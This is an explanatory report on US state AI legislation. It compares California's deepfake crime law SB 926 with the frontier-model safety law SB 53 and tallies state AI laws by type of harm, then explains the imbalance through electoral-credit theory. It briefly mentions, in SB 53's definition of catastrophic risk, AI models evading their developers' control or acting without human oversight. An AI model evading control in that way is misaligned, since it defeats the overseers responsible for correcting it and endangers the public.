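# Visible AI Harms and Catastrophic Risks in Democratic Lawmaking

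## Two kinds of AI law and the dispute about them

Legislatures in many democracies now pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these laws address harms that AI is already causing, such as faked sexual images of real people, chatbots that draw children into dependence, and fabricated recordings of election candidates. Few address the possibility that the most capable AI systems could help someone kill a great many people, or could escape the control of the companies that build them. Legislators, campaigners and scholars disagree about why there are more laws of the first kind and whether that is a mistake. Two California statutes from 2024 and 2025 illustrate the disagreement.

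### A crime and a publication duty

In September 2024 California passed Senate Bill 926 (SB 926), which extended its law on "revenge porn" to deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that show a real person doing or saying what they did not. Under the enacted text, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 926* (2024), an adult commits a crime by intentionally creating and distributing a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of that person in a sexual act. The act is a crime only if a reasonable viewer would take the image for authentic, the adult knew or should have known that distributing it would cause serious emotional distress, and the person in the image suffers that distress.

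A year later, on September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must write, publish and follow a document explaining how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does if so. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

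SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training. This test lets a company know in advance whether the law will cover it, but computing power is only a rough measure of a model's danger. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

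SB 926 protects people who can already be identified. The staff analysis for one of its hearings, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 926* (2024), quotes a Southern California school superintendent on sixteen eighth-graders who were victims of digitally manipulated images. It also mentions the fake pictures of Taylor Swift that spread on X before the 2024 Super Bowl. The people SB 53 protects cannot yet be identified, and its findings refer only to a "concern" that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks".

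That difference also affects committee hearings. CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), from the day of the SB 926 hearing, shows the chair limiting each side of each bill to two witnesses with two minutes each. A victim, a parent or a district attorney can make the case for a deepfake law in that time. Courthouse News' *California legislative committee approves deepfake bill* reports that SB 926's author, Senator Aisha Wahab, cited Swift before a Senate committee. SB 53 had to rely on people who study AI, people who build it, and advocates, who could explain the danger but not describe having lived through it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' staff summary *SB 53* (2025) lists AI research groups such as Redwood Research among the supporters, alongside trade unions and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

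The burden of SB 926 falls on offenders and on local police, prosecutors and courts, which the state does not promise to reimburse. The bill imposes nothing on the companies that sell "nudification" apps, and the Assembly committee had no opposition on file. The burden of SB 53 falls on a few very large firms, which risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The state's Department of Justice also expected to need about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. Eight business associations registered against SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Supporters replied that its requirements were minimal compared with what the companies already did voluntarily.

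Since SB 926 took effect on January 1, 2025, a voter could learn that it works from a local news report of an adult's arrest. The version before the Assembly committee in July 2024 covered any "person", but the enacted law covers only people aged 18 or over. Students who fake pictures of their classmates, the committee's most striking example, therefore mostly fall outside the new crime, though other laws may still apply to them. A voter cannot observe SB 53 working, because it works if a disaster does not happen. The nearest substitute is an annual report on safety incidents, due from January 2027, in which the Office of Emergency Services must anonymise and combine the cases. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public-records law.

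### Punishing users and binding developers

SB 926 is a conduct rule, which forbids individuals from doing a particular thing. The state can punish someone only after they have done it and a prosecutor has proved each element of the crime. SB 53 creates developer duties, which bind the company that builds the system whether or not anyone has been harmed. Unlike a conduct rule, these duties can change what companies build and how they release it, which gives companies a reason to object.

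Laws on both visible harms and catastrophic risks impose duties on AI companies, and the duties can be heavier for visible harms. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve laws on companion chatbots, which are conversational AI products designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user. All twelve require the provider to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to have a protocol for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Connecticut also forbids a company to offer such a bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, contains no comparable ban. The company writes its own safety document, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish that document, for breaking it or for misleading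 the public about it.

Congress used both tools in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, as MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* explains, and requires online platforms to set up a process for removing them after a report.

### How a state bill becomes law, and how federal law can displace it

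Nearly every US state passes laws in the same way. A member introduces a bill in one of two chambers. A committee takes testimony and may amend the bill or let it die, and a bill that costs money usually goes to a second committee that reviews spending. If the full chamber passes the bill, the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must approve the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto, but most states require a supermajority to do so.

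Much of the bargaining happens through amendments. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) lists five amendments to SB 926, and the bill's age limit must have come in with one of the last two, in August 2024. Amendments also make vote totals hard to interpret. The original SB 53 protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the publication duties. One of the later versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would also have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The Senate then passed the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The 37 to 0 vote was on a different version of the bill, so it does not show support for regulating frontier models.

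In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In his veto message he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but criticized the bill as not based on empirical evidence about AI systems. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

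A state law can also lose its force after it passes if federal law on the same matter displaces it, which is called preemption. Congress can make preemption broad or narrow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves state deepfake laws in place, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. A House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would have stopped states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve stricter state laws and displace weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Presidents have less power than Congress to override state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state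 AI laws, but the privacy group EPIC maintains that a president cannot cancel a state statute by order.

Some politicians would divide AI regulation between the state and federal governments by type of harm. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division requires a workable way to distinguish the two kinds of harm.

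### Where the line blurs

Visible near-term harm is damage that AI is already doing to identifiable people. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or comparable damage from misuse of advanced AI or from loss of control over it. SB 53 legally defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

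A cyberattack can be a visible harm or a catastrophic risk, depending mainly on its scale. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's network and shuts its wards for a week. The harm is visible and near-term, the hospital is identifiable, and its patients can testify. Now suppose the gang uses the same model to attack a regional power grid and sixty people die. The software and the method are much the same, but the harm is far larger. SB 53's cyberattack clause applies only where the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover even these sixty deaths if gang members directed each step.

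An early analysis of SB 53 by California legislative staff, on the CalMatters page, mixes the two categories. Its list of severe harms that misused frontier models could cause includes attacks on power grids, disinformation campaigns and "dangerous recommendations from 'therapy' chatbots". The distinction can also blur over time. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 926, called women "canaries in the coal mine" for the abuse of AI and predicted that politicians and elections would be next. On that view, a deepfake law is partly a response to an early warning. Any tally of AI laws by type of harm therefore depends on how the person counting classifies borderline cases, especially cybersecurity.

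### Salience bias as a hypothesis

By June 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), California and New York had adopted frontier safety laws, which put duties on developers of the most capable models because of catastrophic risk. By September, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs when people judge politicians. Calling the imbalance between the two kinds of law "salience bias" adds the hypotheses that vividness produced the difference and that the difference is an error. Either hypothesis could be false while the other is true.

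SB 926 shows how hard the causal claim is to establish. The bill had vivid victims, but it also had no registered opponents and needed little new law. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) notes that most states already prohibited distributing intimate images without consent, and that legislators have been amending those statutes to cover AI. A bill with those two advantages but no vivid victims might have passed just as easily. Polling on AI in general does not settle the matter either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That makes AI salient, but a voter angry about a data center's electricity use and a voter afraid of engineered pandemics could have given the same answer.

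The error claim also requires a standard for how much attention each danger deserves, and people who agree about all the counts can still disagree about that standard.

One explanation of the pattern is that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, so vivid cases lead voters and legislators to overrate the harms they have seen and underrate those they can only imagine. Another is that legislators pass the bills that earn them credit with voters and draw little organised opposition. A third is that legislators are right to put harms already hurting people ahead of dangers whose likelihood nobody can measure well. A separate question is whether laws on visible harms displace work on catastrophic risk by using up attention, time and political will, or build governing capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal powers, information and coalitions that a government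 needs to regulate AI.

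## US state AI laws counted by type of harm, 2023 to 2026

Counts of state AI bills and laws can show how large the imbalance is and at what stage of lawmaking it arises, though no two counts agree. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state legislators and their staff, tracks AI bills, as do several private groups. For 2025, the broader trackers found between 73 and 159 new state AI laws, and a narrower one found about 20. Much of this spread comes from how trackers define an AI law, which matters here because some definitions exclude most deepfake laws.

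### Totals by year

MultiState, a firm that follows state bills for its clients, found fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to its public tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 634 bills and 99 new laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 new laws for 2025. Bills aimed at the private sector increased just as steeply, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to NCSL counts reported in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

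New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 107 state AI laws in 2024, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *State Lawmakers Pass More than 200 Tech Policy Laws in 2024* (2024). *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 159 for 2025. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards, has the lowest of the broad counts, with 73 laws by late October 2025.

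The latest 2026 totals cover only part of the year. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a count of over 800 bills by March 20 from NCSL's tracker. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by July 1, and the Transparency Coalition (2026) counted 84 measures by the end of June.

| Period | Who counted | Bills introduced | New laws |
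|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MultiState | fewer than 200 | – |
| 2024 | MultiState | 634 | 99 |
| 2024 | NYU, in Center for Social Media and Politics | – | 107 |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025 | NYU, in Brennen and colleagues | – | 159 |
| 2025, to late October | Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 |
| 2026, to March 20 | NCSL, in Free State Foundation | over 800 | – |
| 2026, to June 30 | Transparency Coalition | – | 84 "passed or enacted" |
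| 2026, to July 1 | NYU, in Brennen | – | 109 |

The enactment rate, the share of introduced bills that became law, was about 16% in 2024 (99 of 634) and about 12% in 2025 (144 of 1,208), according to MultiState. The rate fell because the number of bills nearly doubled while the number of laws rose by 45%. MultiState notes that, on average, fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law, so AI bills as a whole pass at about the usual rate.

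Brennen counted 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. The Transparency Coalition counted more measures by June 2026 than in the first ten months of 2025, but its 2026 figure includes bills that legislatures had passed and governors had not yet signed, while its 2025 figure covers only signed laws. Brennen's comparison is the better guide to the trend because it counts the same thing over the same period in both years.

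Some of the drop he found is due to the legislative calendar, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and Texas passes many AI laws. According to AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, Texas considered 41 bills in the five most common topic areas in 2025 and enacted more than a quarter of them. New York considered 76 and passed relatively few.

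The mid-year counts also exclude laws signed in the autumn. California legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, the last day of their session, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Newsom signed several of them in September, including SB 947, on employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots. New York's governor signed another companion-chatbot law on October 28, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

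In 2025, states had enacted 121 of their eventual 159 AI laws by July 1, by NYU's count. If the proportion is the same in 2026, the 109 laws enacted by July would grow to roughly 143 by December. That would be slightly fewer than in 2025, though one large package from California could make up the difference.

### What each tracker counts

MultiState uses the widest definition, which it built by merging the interests of hundreds of clients. Its "AI-related" bills include those that set up study committees, fund AI education, guarantee a "right to compute", or deal with self-driving cars and facial recognition. A law that lets a company test autonomous vehicles therefore counts the same as SB 53.

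NYU's center counts AI as one of eight technology topics, along with others such as privacy, child online safety and data centers. Legislators passed 345 laws across the eight in 2025. A law on children's use of chatbots fits both AI and child online safety, so the AI total depends partly on where the center files such laws. The center also counted 37 data-center laws separately in 2025, and including them under AI would raise the total.

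The Transparency Coalition tracked fewer bills than MultiState, nearly 600 in 45 states, and stopped counting in late October, before New York's governor had finished acting on the year's bills. Its count is half of MultiState's, but its enactment rate is almost identical. Seventy-three of its bills became law, or about 12%. Enactment rates seem to depend less than totals on what a tracker includes, provided that it uses the same criteria for bills and laws.

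*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, tracked only 210 bills in 42 states, choosing those that could affect private companies developing or using AI. It left out bills that merely mention AI, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, public education and workforce development. Leaving out criminal statutes and election bills removes most deepfake bills, such as California's SB 926, which extended a criminal offence to faked sexual images. The count is therefore useful for studying regulation of the AI industry, but it covers very little of the most common kind of AI law, which deals with deepfakes.

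Its count of "enacted" bills also needs correcting. The 20 bills on Gluck and colleagues' list had passed both chambers, but governors had signed only 11 when the Forum went to press. Of the other nine, California's governor vetoed two, according to the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026): AB 1064, on children's access to companion chatbots, and SB 11, on digital replicas. A third, SB 7, on automated decisions at work, is missing from the list of private-sector mandates in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which suggests that it failed too. That leaves 17 laws from 210 bills, or about 8%, compared with nearly 10% on the uncorrected list.

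Smaller counting conventions can also shift enactment rates by a few points. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts such a pair as two bills introduced and one law enacted, so the enactment rate is 50% even when the bill passes. Two Virginia bills in MultiState's 2025 list became law in 2024, because Virginia's session spanned both years. In 23 states, bills left over from 2025 stayed alive in 2026, so a bill can count as introduced in one year and enacted in another. MultiState's own pages also differ by one in places, with 144 or 145 laws for 2025 and 634 or 635 bills for 2024, but those differences are too small to matter.

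The trackers differ most in how they sort bills by subject. MultiState found 64 bills in 2025 on state governments' own use of AI. According to Gluck and colleagues, NCSL's "government use" category held 12.5% of its 1,033 bills, which is about 129. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found 223 on "public-sector governance". Gluck and colleagues also sorted NCSL's bills by whether they placed obligations on industry, and reported 295 that did and 685 that did not, which leaves 53 unaccounted for. Any rate by type of harm depends on similar classification judgements, so a difference of two or three points between categories is not meaningful.

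### Enactment rates by harm in 2025

The most useful breakdown is MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), published in the middle of the year, when most legislatures had adjourned. MultiState counted 1,080 AI bills introduced by then, 301 of them about deepfakes. Sixty-eight of the deepfake bills became law (about 23%), compared with 9 of 83 bills on AI in health care (about 11%) and 13 of 64 on state governments' own use of AI (about 20%).

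Deepfake bills raise the average passage rate, so comparing them with that average understates their advantage. MultiState put the overall share of bills that became law at less than 11%, which means at most 118 laws from 1,080 bills. Excluding the 68 deepfake laws leaves no more than 50, from 779 other bills. So about 6% of bills on other AI subjects had passed by that point, and deepfake bills had passed at between three and four times that rate.

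It is unclear exactly how many of the 68 deepfake laws dealt with sexual images, though MultiState's page supports saying that most did. MultiState gives 68 as the total for deepfake laws of every kind, then in the next sentence as the number that address sexual deepfakes "specifically (as opposed to political deepfakes)". Elsewhere on the page, it says that most of the 68 target sexual deepfakes. It also treats laws on digital replicas (authorised AI likenesses used commercially) as a subset of deepfake legislation, and names four states that enacted them that year. If those four laws are among the 68 and none of them also covers sexual images, the sexual total cannot exceed 64.

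MultiState counted 68 deepfake laws in mid-2025, 65 in November and 67 at the end of the year. Legislators did not repeal three laws over the summer, so the firm must have reclassified some. In November it listed two laws on sexual deepfakes under mandates on private companies, which may explain part of the drop.

Election deepfake laws are harder to count. MultiState says that many states adopted laws on political deepfakes in 2024, ahead of that year's election, and that sexual deepfakes dominated in 2025. Other counts of introduced bills differ. DU CAID, a website that sorts deepfake bills by subject, lists roughly 130 on elections and about 40 on non-consensual intimate images. It records 69 of the election bills as "advanced", which does not necessarily mean they became law. PYMNTS (2025), a trade publication, names intimate images and child sexual abuse material as the two biggest targets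 of 2025 bills, but counts only 53 bills for both together, about a sixth of MultiState's 301. NCSL placed about 46 of its 2025 bills (4.5%) in its elections category and about 31 (3%) in its category for child sexual abuse material. These sources do not provide enough information to calculate a separate enactment rate for election deepfakes in 2025.

Bills on automated decisions, which cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, did worst. The broadest versions would have required companies to guard against discrimination. Brennen and colleagues found that legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025 and that every one failed. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut and Utah did pass narrower provisions by amending existing laws. An applicant turned away by a faulty algorithm has already been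 harmed, so present harm alone does not explain which problems produce many laws.

### The rate for frontier bills

The Future of Privacy Forum's data give the only estimate here of how many frontier bills legislators introduced in 2025. Gluck and colleagues report percentages of a chart, without absolute numbers. Bills on frontier models and foundation models (large general-purpose systems) make up 2.9% of the chart, and bills labelled "AI safety" make up 5.4%.

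The Forum evidently calculated these percentages from the total number of labels, since some bills carry more than one. They cannot be shares of the 210 bills, because the smallest is 0.4%, for finance, and a single bill would be nearly 0.5%. The percentages fit a total of about 239 labels, of which 1 is 0.4%, 7 are 2.9% and 13 are 5.4%.

Two of the roughly seven frontier bills became law: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety reporting duties on frontier developers. That is about 29%, higher than the rate for deepfakes, but with so few bills a single decision can change the rate greatly. In late November 2025, before New York's governor had decided on the RAISE Act, the rate was 14%, and a veto would have kept it there.

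The result also depends on what counts as a frontier bill. The Forum's "AI safety" label covers bills that require safety testing, published safety protocols or whistleblower protection, which are typical of laws about catastrophic risk. Adding the 13 bills with this label to the 7 frontier bills lowers the enactment rate to 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, because none of the 20 bills on the Forum's list of passed measures carries the "AI safety" label. Some bills may carry both labels, which would make the total smaller and the rate a little higher. Others may concern ordinary product safety and not belong in the comparison. The enactment rate for frontier bills in 2025 was therefore between about 10% and 29%.

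| Subject, 2025 | Bills introduced | Became law | Rate | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, all kinds | 301 | 68 | 23% | MultiState, mid-2025 |
| Government use of AI | 64 | 13 | 20% | MultiState, mid-2025 |
| Health care | 83 | 9 | 11% | MultiState, mid-2025 |
| Comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination | dozens | 0 | 0% | Brennen and colleagues, full year |
| Frontier models | about 7 | 2 | 29% | Gluck and colleagues for bills; MultiState for laws |
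| Frontier models and "AI safety" | about 20 | 2 | 10% | as above |

### Few bills or few successes

The larger difference between frontier and deepfake bills is in the number introduced. These rates don't suggest that legislatures reject frontier bills far more often. If the seven frontier bills had passed at the deepfake rate of 23%, the states would have enacted one or two of them, and they enacted two. The wider group of 20 bills would have produced four or five laws, still far fewer than the 68 deepfake laws. At that rate, legislators would have needed to introduce hundreds of frontier bills to match the deepfake total.

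This calculation combines two trackers with different definitions and cut-off dates, so only its broad result, that introductions are the main source of the gap, is fairly reliable. That result would be wrong only if the Forum had missed most frontier bills, which seems unlikely because it was looking for bills that put duties on companies, as frontier bills do.

The obstacles that keep bills from passing can also reduce the number introduced. A legislator who expects fierce lobbying, or a veto like the one that ended SB 1047, may never file a bill. The few who do file may have unusual expertise, a friendly governor or a strong coalition, in which case their success rate is a poor predictor of how the next bill would fare. Bill counts also don't distinguish legislators who never considered a frontier AI bill from those who considered one and judged it hopeless.

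The bills that passed differed from those introduced in their sponsors' party. Democrats introduced about 75% of the bills the Forum tracked in 2025 but only about 60% of those that passed, according to Gluck and colleagues. A bill with a Republican sponsor was therefore about twice as likely to pass as one with a Democratic sponsor. This gap partly reflects the kinds of bills each party sponsored. Republicans leaned toward bills on government use and liability protections, while Democrats more often proposed transparency and consumer protection. Democrats sponsored both frontier laws.

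Chatbot bills suggest how a high enactment rate changes when many more legislators introduce bills. Chatbots accounted for 3.8% of the Forum's labels in 2025, or about nine. Four measures with that label, in California, Maine, New York and Utah, became law, a rate of over 40%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states the next year. Brennen had counted 14 new companion-chatbot laws by July 1, which gives a rate of about 11%. That rate is a little too low, because the denominator covers more of the year and more kinds of chatbot than the numerator. Still, the number of laws more than tripled while the rate fell sharply. A similar rush of frontier bills might well lower their enactment rate but produce more laws.

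### The mix in 2026

By Brennen's count, companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI lawmaking in the first half of 2026. In 2025, only California and New York, both run by Democrats, had enacted companion-chatbot laws. By July 2026, six more states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers had enacted such laws or similar ones, as had eight where Republicans held all three. Brennen's count is higher than the twelve states Tobey and colleagues found because it includes the similar laws. Proposed causes of the surge include parents' alarm about particular cases and the federal government's exemption of child-safety laws from its campaign against state regulation.

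States continued to pass laws on AI in health care. Brennen counted at least six new laws that restrict health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. By contrast, no state had passed a bill on liability for harm caused by AI tools as of Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), though many had introduced one.

Broad rules on automated decisions fared even worse in 2026 than in 2025. Colorado's legislators sharply scaled back the best-known of these laws, which the state had enacted in 2024. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Narrower rules survived, including California's SB 947 and a handful of laws on pricing software.

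States continued to pass deepfake laws, and Brennen lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the topics on which Republican and Democratic states were converging. Deepfake laws made up nearly half of all AI laws in 2025, but neither Brennen nor the Transparency Coalition gives a later total that would show whether that share held.

One more state, Illinois, adopted a frontier law in the first half of 2026. The Transparency Coalition records it as the third state with safety rules for the largest models and the first to require independent audits of them. At the start of December, a technology trade association also highlighted the Illinois audit requirement (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). By the middle of 2026, states had adopted three frontier laws in total, compared with 14 chatbot laws in six months. That gap is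 still wide, but much narrower than in 2025, when there were 67 deepfake laws and two frontier laws.

States had enacted 28 laws on data centers by July 2026, many of which give states more control over construction and electricity costs. These laws respond to a visible effect of AI, but NYU doesn't include them in its AI total. Including them would raise the number of laws on present harms by a quarter, although they don't regulate what chatbots or image generators do.

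### What a count of laws misses

Bill counts give every law equal weight, though laws differ greatly in how many people and companies they affect. Criminal law in the United States is mostly state law, so each state that wants its prosecutors to charge people who make sexual deepfakes has to amend its own code. States that have done so often pass further laws to cover minors, add penalties or create a right to sue. Sixty-seven deepfake laws in a year therefore partly reflect many legislatures making the same decision separately.

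The count of three frontier laws understates their reach, because there are few frontier developers and one state's rules can bind them all. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks on their websites, where people in any state can read them. If a fourth state copied SB 53, the count would rise by a third, but the companies would have almost nothing new to do. A state's first deepfake offence, by contrast, gives its prosecutors a power they lacked. Even so, the count of 67 deepfake laws overstates how much new protection each one adds, especially since the TAKE IT DOWN Act made publishing such images a federal crime in May 2025.

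SB 53 has wide reach because it regulates companies with national products, but some laws on visible harms do the same. Texas, for instance, requires apps and websites that host deepfakes to take down sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request. California's AB 621 makes services that knowingly help deepfake pornography sites operate liable for the results. A chatbot company facing New York's restrictions must either build a separate version for New Yorkers or change the product for everyone. Judging laws by reach therefore gives more weight to duties on developers than to conduct rules, whatever harm they concern. Reach does not by itself show that states have done enough about catastrophic risk, because a law can apply to every developer and require little of each.

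Counts also obscure differences in legal force. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require. Twenty-seven contained no mandate, and 22 bound only public bodies. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes, mainly by punishing or prohibiting conduct. The remaining 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

The size of the gap depends on which laws are counted. The two frontier laws are about 1.4% of all 144 laws and 7% of the 28 that bind companies. In November, when 26 laws bound companies, MultiState listed only two of them under sexual deepfakes, and five dealt with chatbots. The firm acknowledges that a few laws it files under deepfakes, such as the Texas takedown rule, also bind websites, so the true number of deepfake laws that bind companies is somewhat higher. Among laws that put duties on AI companies, the ratio of visible to catastrophic harms in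 2025 was therefore a few to one, while the headline count of deepfake laws gives more than thirty to one.

Even among laws that bind companies, one may do far more than another. Connecticut's 2026 act, which the Transparency Coalition counts as one law, runs to 74 pages and covers chatbots, parental controls, employment decisions, whistleblowers and the labelling of AI content. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation, yet a tracker that includes study bills counts it the same as Connecticut's act. Texas passed a broad AI act in 2025 after legislators had removed many of its duties on private companies or limited them to government.

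Colorado enacted a law on high-risk AI in 2024, passed a second in 2025 to postpone the first until June 2026, and replaced the original law with a narrower one in 2026. A tracker with a broad definition of AI law can count all three, although the second delayed the state's protections and the third weakened them.

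## The view that legislators pass what earns credit and costs little

A legislator can believe that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to deserve a law and still spend the session on something else, because the law would win few votes and make determined enemies. The states' short list of frontier bills in 2025 therefore need not mean that legislators misjudged the danger. On this view, legislators favor laws on visible harms over laws on catastrophic risks because of what elections reward, and they would do so even if they estimated every risk accurately.

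### Credit needs a visible act and a visible person

*Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), by the political scientist David Mayhew, is the classic statement of this idea. Mayhew asked how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about winning the next election, and argued that the answer describes much of what they do. One such behavior is credit claiming, which means trying to be seen as personally responsible for a benefit to voters. Credit is easiest to claim for something small and particular, such as a local bridge or a veteran's recovered pension, because few voters believe that one member out of 535 brought down inflation. Another is position taking, which means saying things or casting votes that constituents like. A member can benefit from taking a popular position whether or not anything happens afterwards.

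R. Douglas Arnold added in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can reward or punish a legislator for an effect only if they notice it, connect it to something the government did, and connect that act to the legislator. Arnold called this traceability. It applies to burdens as well as benefits, so legislators who want to pass a useful but painful measure may leave the painful details to an agency or bury them in a larger bill.

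A frontier safety law earns legislators little credit, because voters cannot notice a disaster that did not happen, let alone connect its absence to a statute or a sponsor.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Natural disasters allow a test of this reasoning, since governments can spend money before a flood or after it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied presidential votes in more than 3,000 US counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared these votes with federal disaster spending and with damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes in the three years before each election. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. Their model controlled for each county's permanent features, such as a coastline or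 a long Republican tradition, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

Voters rewarded relief spending: an increase from $1 to $10 a person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and not statistically significant. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about sixteen to one. Counties also received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra found no such pattern for preparedness.

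Relief earned votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded shared purposes such as clearing debris, which is broadly consistent with Mayhew's account of particular benefits.

Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending came to $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within a single cycle. Protection lasts longer than that, so they also counted later savings, assuming that protection wears out at 6% a year and discounting the future at 4% a year. This brought the total to about $15 saved per dollar.

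That figure is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already funded the most urgent ones. The figure is also imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105% estimate is 0.042, so a conventional 95% range for the total is about $3 to $27 per dollar, though even the low end would justify more preparedness than voters rewarded.

Healy and Malhotra also tested whether voters gave no credit because they lost track of which president had paid for a project. If so, projects begun and finished within one presidential term should have earned some credit. They earned none, and larger projects did no better than small ones. This counts against the simplest version of the traceability argument, but voters still have nothing to notice about a levee finished on schedule until the next flood, and then only damage that did not occur.

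A programme with more publicity may have won more votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties between 1996 and 2000, relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra regard this as only suggestive, because something else about the chosen counties could explain it.

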